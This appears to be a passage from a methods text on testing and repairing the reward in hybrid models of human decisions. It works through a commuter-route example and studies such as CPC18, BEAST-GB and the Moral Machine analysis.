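Whether the spread matters depends on how the reward will be used. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose considering every reward that fits and choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case error. In the commuter model, the predicted share of commuters who stay on the fast route after it slows to 20 minutes varies from 7% to 60% for penalties between 0 and 0.30. The forecast with the smallest worst-case error is about 33%, but it could be wrong by 27 percentage points, which makes it nearly useless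 for planning roadworks even if the held-out loss is low.

Passing this test means much less than failing it, because all the versions may share the same mistaken assumption. With a size penalty on all three corrections, the commuter model's estimate stays between 0.167 and 0.179 for every seed and penalty strength, although the true value is 0.30.

A stricter version of the test calculates the profile loss for a wide range of rewards, refitting only the correction for each one. This can find rewards that fit well but that ordinary training never reaches, such as the commuters' true penalty of 0.30.

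### Looking for a pattern in the correction

The third test examines what the correction has learned. The modeler calculates the correction for each available action, subtracts the mean within each state, and uses regression to see what predicts the result. The regression should include the features already in the reward, features the reward might be missing, the person's past actions, and the outcomes of those actions.

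Suppose a commuter took the middle route yesterday and got stuck in a jam. If the jam lowers today's correction for that route, this suggests that the reward or planner is missing something about delays. If merely having taken the route raises the correction, that suggests a habit. The regression needs to include both past actions and their outcomes because people tend to repeat actions that worked out well. If it included only one, its estimated effect could partly reflect the effect of the other.

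A well-designed experiment can separate them more cleanly. In *Model based planners reflect on their model-free propensities*, participants chose between pictures of people, each of whom favored certain animals, and the animals determined the payoffs. When the person they had just chosen was unavailable, participants were more likely to choose someone else who favored the same animal if that animal had just paid off. The effect was 0.87 in log-odds, about six times its standard error. A habit of choosing the first person couldn't have caused this, because that person was unavailable. The analysis also controlled for each animal's underlying chance of paying off, since an animal that has just paid off is more likely to be in a period when it pays off often.

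Even a clear link to outcomes doesn't prove that the reward is missing a term, because the error may be in the planner's model of the world. For example, the commuter may have learned that the middle route is now slow, while the planner still uses the old travel time.

The modeler should also look for patterns using information available before each choice. Grouping decisions by what people did, as MATILDA's breakdown by type of move does, can exaggerate a pattern.

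In the commuter example, this test favors the wrong model because the habit itself varies with travel time. A size penalty guarantees that the fitted corrections have no linear relationship with travel time, so an analyst running the regression would see no sign that the correction had absorbed that effect, even though the fitted value of 0.18 is wrong. With the correct value of 0.30, the corrections rise by an average of 0.12 per minute, and the analyst might conclude that they are absorbing part of the reward when they actually represent the habit.

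### Changing the world and comparing predictions

For the fourth test, the modeler changes something with a known effect, such as travel times or payoffs, and records what people do. The modeler can also change the goal if they know what the new reward should be, for instance because participants now earn money for a different result. Without refitting anything, the modeler then compares predictions from the full hybrid, from its reward and planner without the correction, and from a direct behavior model.

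If the hybrid predicts the new choices better than the direct model, the reward probably remains useful after the change. If the reward part predicts them better alone than with the correction, the correction probably depended on the old conditions. If the direct model does as well as the hybrid, the hybrid's success provides no evidence for the reward. This can happen even after large changes. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) reports that Centaur, a direct behavior model, can predict choices in experiments with a modified structure and in entirely new domains.

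#### Whether the habit survives the change

Suppose the fast route slows to 20 minutes and we know that the commuters' habits will persist. As before, the hybrid with a penalty of 0.18 predicts that 20% will stay on the route, but only 7% will, so the test exposes the error.

If we know the habits will disappear, we can remove the correction before making the forecast. With a penalty of 0.18, the reward alone then predicts 22%, but the true share is 15%, so the test exposes the error in this case too.

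The result is harder to interpret if we don't know how the roadworks affect people's habits. If a traffic counter shows that 15% of commuters still use the slowed route, the penalty could be 0.30 with no habits remaining, or 0.21 with habits unchanged. Counting traffic on the other two routes may help, because the middle route will have three times as many commuters as the slow one if habits persist, but 4.5 times as many if they disappear. However, the roadworks might change only people's attachment to the slowed route, in which case the ratio would stay at three to one and any penalty could explain the result.

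Sometimes the modeler can choose a situation where habits and rewards are easier to tell apart. Habits have little time to change on the first day of a slowdown, and people who have just moved to the city have no habits on its roads. In both cases, people need to know the current travel times, or the test will measure their knowledge as well as their preferences.

#### Why the new situations matter

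*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) reports a large comparison of this kind, using data from 44 groups of people who had reported how much guaranteed money they considered as good as a given lottery. It compares two economic models with two flexible machine-learning methods. The economic models are expected utility, which weights the value of each prize by its probability, and a version of prospect theory. The machine-learning methods include random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

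With each model fitted and tested on the same group, both machine-learning methods beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The differences were small. Prospect theory's error was on average 6% higher than random forest's.

They then fitted each model to one group and tested it on another. Because some groups are harder to predict than others, they divided each error by the lowest error that any of their models achieved when fitted to the new group. The middle 90% of these ratios ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for random forest, so random forest's worst failures were much larger.

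This difference almost disappeared when Andrews and colleagues compared only groups that had seen the same lotteries, so the random forest's poor predictions came from new lotteries rather than new people. A modeler who tests a hybrid on new people facing familiar choices may therefore learn very little about its reward. The machine-learning methods also did relatively better when trained on three groups instead of one, so their disadvantage might shrink with more varied data. The study supports using structured models for new situations, but neither economic model had a learned correction, so the results don't show whether a hybrid's reward is right.

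#### When a hybrid transfers well with a bad reward

Shah and colleagues also tested predictions after moving the walls of the mazes but keeping the rewards the same. The table shows their results for simulated people who planned perfectly.

| Planner in the model | Share of maximum reward earned | Actions predicted after walls moved |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learned, starting from optimal planning | 88.5% | 63.6% |
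| Learned from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The model that predicted best after the change had by far the worst reward. When a model learns the planner and the reward together, the reward can end up being valid only with that planner. For example, if the planner learned to prefer low numbers, a reward with all its signs reversed would work perfectly. The two parts would still predict well together in a new maze, but the reward would mislead anyone who used it with another planner.

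The exact planner's low accuracy doesn't mean that the reward inferred with it was wrong. Shah and colleagues note that several moves are often equally good, which makes it hard to predict the one a person takes. The learned planners may have learned regularities in how the simulated people chose among equally good moves. To test the reward, the modeler has to check it with a standard planner and not just measure how well the whole model transfers.

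BEAST-GB, a hybrid model of choices between lotteries, raises a similar problem with real people. Its theoretical part, BEAST, simulates people who score each option by adding its estimated expected value, the average of a few imagined outcomes, and random noise. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) lists the tendencies these imagined outcomes are meant to capture, such as avoiding immediate regret and making the worst outcome as good as possible. BEAST-GB passes BEAST's predictions to gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The trees also use descriptions of the lotteries and features based on BEAST's assumptions.

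*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports on CPC18, a competition in which researchers submitted 20 models to predict choices in 60 new problems. Each model's score is the number of people we would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. BEAST-GB won with 23.7. A purely behavioral model based on BEAST came second with 22.7, which wasn't significantly worse, and the only entry that used no behavioral theory scored 15.2.

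The later journal article, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), finds that BEAST-GB also predicts choices in experimental settings it wasn't trained on, and does so better than direct generalization from the choices people made elsewhere.

This is impressive for the hybrid as a whole, but BEAST could be wrong and still be useful to it. Plonsky and colleagues explain that a method based on decision trees would do just as well if we reversed every BEAST prediction, turning 80% into 20%, because the trees would learn to reverse it again. The second-place model is better evidence for the theory because it did almost as well without any machine learning.

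Other results from the competition data show how much error a learned part can hide. For problems without feedback, a version of prospect theory with no random errors scored 0.97, meaning it predicted people's choices about as well as observing a single other person would. When Plonsky and colleagues gave its predictions to a random forest along with descriptions of the problems, the score rose to 6.13. BEAST scored 15.24 on its own and 16.75 with a random forest. The combined scores alone would show that BEAST was more useful, but not how poorly this version of prospect theory did by itself.

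#### Tests of changed choices and changed dynamics

Laboratory studies can test the parts separately by letting people learn about some options and then offering those options in new combinations. In *Training diversity promotes absolute-value-guided choice*, people averaged 83% accuracy on new pairs, while simulations of a model that learned only preferences between options averaged 66%. A model that learned only the value of each option also failed to explain people's choices, because it predicted the same accuracy for familiar and new pairs, and people's accuracy differed between the two.

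A similar experiment exposed errors in how models represented value. *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* compared a model that learned absolute payoffs with one that learned payoffs relative to their context. Both mispredicted how often people would choose options of intermediate value in a later transfer test. A model that combined the two did best in the overall comparison.

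Changing how actions lead to outcomes is a more demanding test, since rewards that explain the same behavior can imply different best actions after the change. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, suggest averaging over a limited set of the rewards that fit the behavior and planning with the result. A policy's expected total reward is a linear function of the reward, so the policy that does best on average across the set is also the best policy for the average reward. They support the method with proofs and numerical simulations. Averaging reduces the risk of relying on one badly chosen reward, but it doesn't identify the person's actual reward.

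### Comparing the reward with outside evidence

The fifth test compares the reward with evidence not used to fit the hybrid. For example, a modeler could ask commuters how much extra time they would accept to avoid a toll, or observe their choices in a city where they have no driving habits. The comparison should use a quantity that means the same thing in both settings, such as how much a person would pay to save a minute, rather than raw weights, which also depend on how consistently people choose.

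Even imprecise outside evidence can help. Suppose a survey suggests that the commuters' penalty is between 0.20 and 0.40 per minute. If their habits persist, the forecast for the slowed route falls between 3% and 17%. A forecast of 10% would be wrong by at most 7 percentage points, compared with 27 before the survey. Lazzati and Metelli describe this more generally as keeping only the rewards compatible with every source of evidence.

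This improvement depends on the survey being right. People might say they would pay more for a quick trip than they actually would, and a minute may be worth less to them on vacation than on the way to work. If the survey disagrees with the hybrid's reward, the reward could be wrong, the survey could be wrong, or people could want different things in the two settings. Agreement is stronger evidence that the reward is right if the two sources are unlikely to share errors.

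Published estimates are another source of parameters. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) measured how well three theories predicted people's valuations of lotteries when the theories' parameters came from earlier research instead of the new data. It scored predictions on a scale from a simple baseline to the best achievable predictor. Expected utility kept 85% of the score it reached when fitted to the new data, and prospect theory kept 66%. Disappointment aversion, in which people particularly dislike outcomes that fall short of their expectations, kept only 3%.

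The score for disappointment aversion suggests that its good fit came almost entirely from adjusting its parameters to the data. But a theory with a high percentage isn't necessarily the most accurate. Expected utility kept more of its score than prospect theory did, yet prospect theory did better in Einsiedler's overall comparison. The percentages also depend on how much earlier estimates vary, because she averaged the errors over parameter values drawn from the whole published range. A theory could get a lower percentage because researchers disagree about its parameters, even if their average estimate is good.

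For a hybrid, the modeler could likewise set the reward's weights to published values and refit only the correction. If the hybrid then predicts just as well, the published values are compatible with the new data. But a completely free correction would let any reward pass this test, so the modeler also needs to check how well the published reward predicts without the correction, or how large the correction has to be.

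### Repairing the reward

When one of these tests finds a problem, the correction may contain clues about how to fix it. The modeler looks for a recognizable pattern in the correction, writes it as a term that also makes sense in new situations, adds that term to the reward, and refits the whole hybrid. The correction should then shrink without making held-out predictions worse, and the reward should predict better after a change in the world. The modeler can repeat this until no clear pattern remains or new terms stop improving the predictions.

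#### Scientific regret minimization

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) developed a version of this process. They used 15.2 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should save when it can't save everyone. Their first model gave each type of person or animal a value and added up the values on each side. It also penalized making the car swerve and saving pedestrians who were crossing illegally. This model correctly predicted 75.6% of held-out decisions, compared with 76.8% for a neural network.

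In a large dataset, the biggest differences between a model's predictions and people's recorded choices often come from noise, so Agrawal and colleagues could have been misled if they had looked for their model's errors there. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people instead of a dog and three cats. The model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants made that choice, so the model's prediction was probably more accurate than the recorded figure.

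They therefore looked for the dilemmas where the model and the network disagreed most. Comparing the model with the network instead of the recorded choices replaces the noise in those choices with the network's prediction errors, so it helps once there is enough data to make those errors smaller than the noise. The method is named after the regret over errors that a better model would have avoided.

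The largest disagreements involved a person crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal crossing legally on the other side. Most participants saved the person. The simpler model often predicted the opposite because its penalties for illegal crossing and swerving together outweighed the difference in value between the person and the animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule favoring humans over animals and similar rules for other comparisons, such as young versus old. They then refitted the model and looked for new patterns.

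| Model | Accuracy | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.6% | 0.526 nats |
| With six broad comparisons | 76.0% | 0.511 nats |
| With more specific comparisons | 76.4% | 0.510 nats |
| With combinations of two conditions | 76.4% | 0.502 nats |
| With combinations of three conditions | 76.8% | 0.500 nats |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.500 nats |

After four rounds, the model predicted about as well as the network, and people could still read every term and its weight. Searching through many possible rules can turn up chance patterns, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their discoveries in new experiments with preregistered predictions.

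In the first experiment, people choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other humans, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant. The second experiment tested whether people blamed children less for crossing illegally when no adult was with them. The researchers found three of the four differences they expected, and no significant difference in seven of the eight cases where they expected none. The third experiment tested how people judged pedestrians when it wasn't clear whether they were crossing legally, and all eight predictions were correct.

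These experiments are good evidence that the patterns are real. But the method can find only patterns that the network has learned, and matching the network's accuracy doesn't show that each rule represents something people want. The approach isn't limited to moral judgments, since Plonsky and colleagues also used the hybrid model BEAST-GB to refine its underlying theory.

#### Whether the repair turns habits into wants

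The repair process gives the analyst a lot of freedom. An analyst who sees an unexplained preference for the middle route can call it a desire to avoid tolls, add it to the reward, and report that the correction has disappeared. If the cause was habit, the analyst has only moved the error. In the Moral Machine model, the penalty for swerving might represent a moral objection to intervening, or just a tendency to leave things as they are. Finding the same behavior in new participants doesn't show which explanation is right.

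A shrinking correction doesn't show that the reward is right either. In the commuter example, adding a bonus of 0.20 for the middle route and setting the time penalty to 0.18 reproduces all three shares exactly. The correction then falls to zero, even though the true time penalty is 0.30.

The best reply to this objection is that the two labels lead to different predictions. Suppose the analyst claims that commuters like the middle route because it is the only one without a toll. If that is right and the city adds the same toll there, the bonus should disappear and the route's share should fall from 30% to 26%. If the bonus instead comes from a habit that doesn't respond to tolls, the share should stay at 30%. With about a thousand recorded trips, a standard test would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

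A new term therefore shouldn't count as part of what people want until it has passed a test like this. Ideally, the analyst chooses the test before seeing the result and includes some people who haven't had a chance to form the habit. If that isn't possible, it is safer to keep the term separate from both the reward and the correction, and to make one forecast in which the term persists and another in which it disappears.
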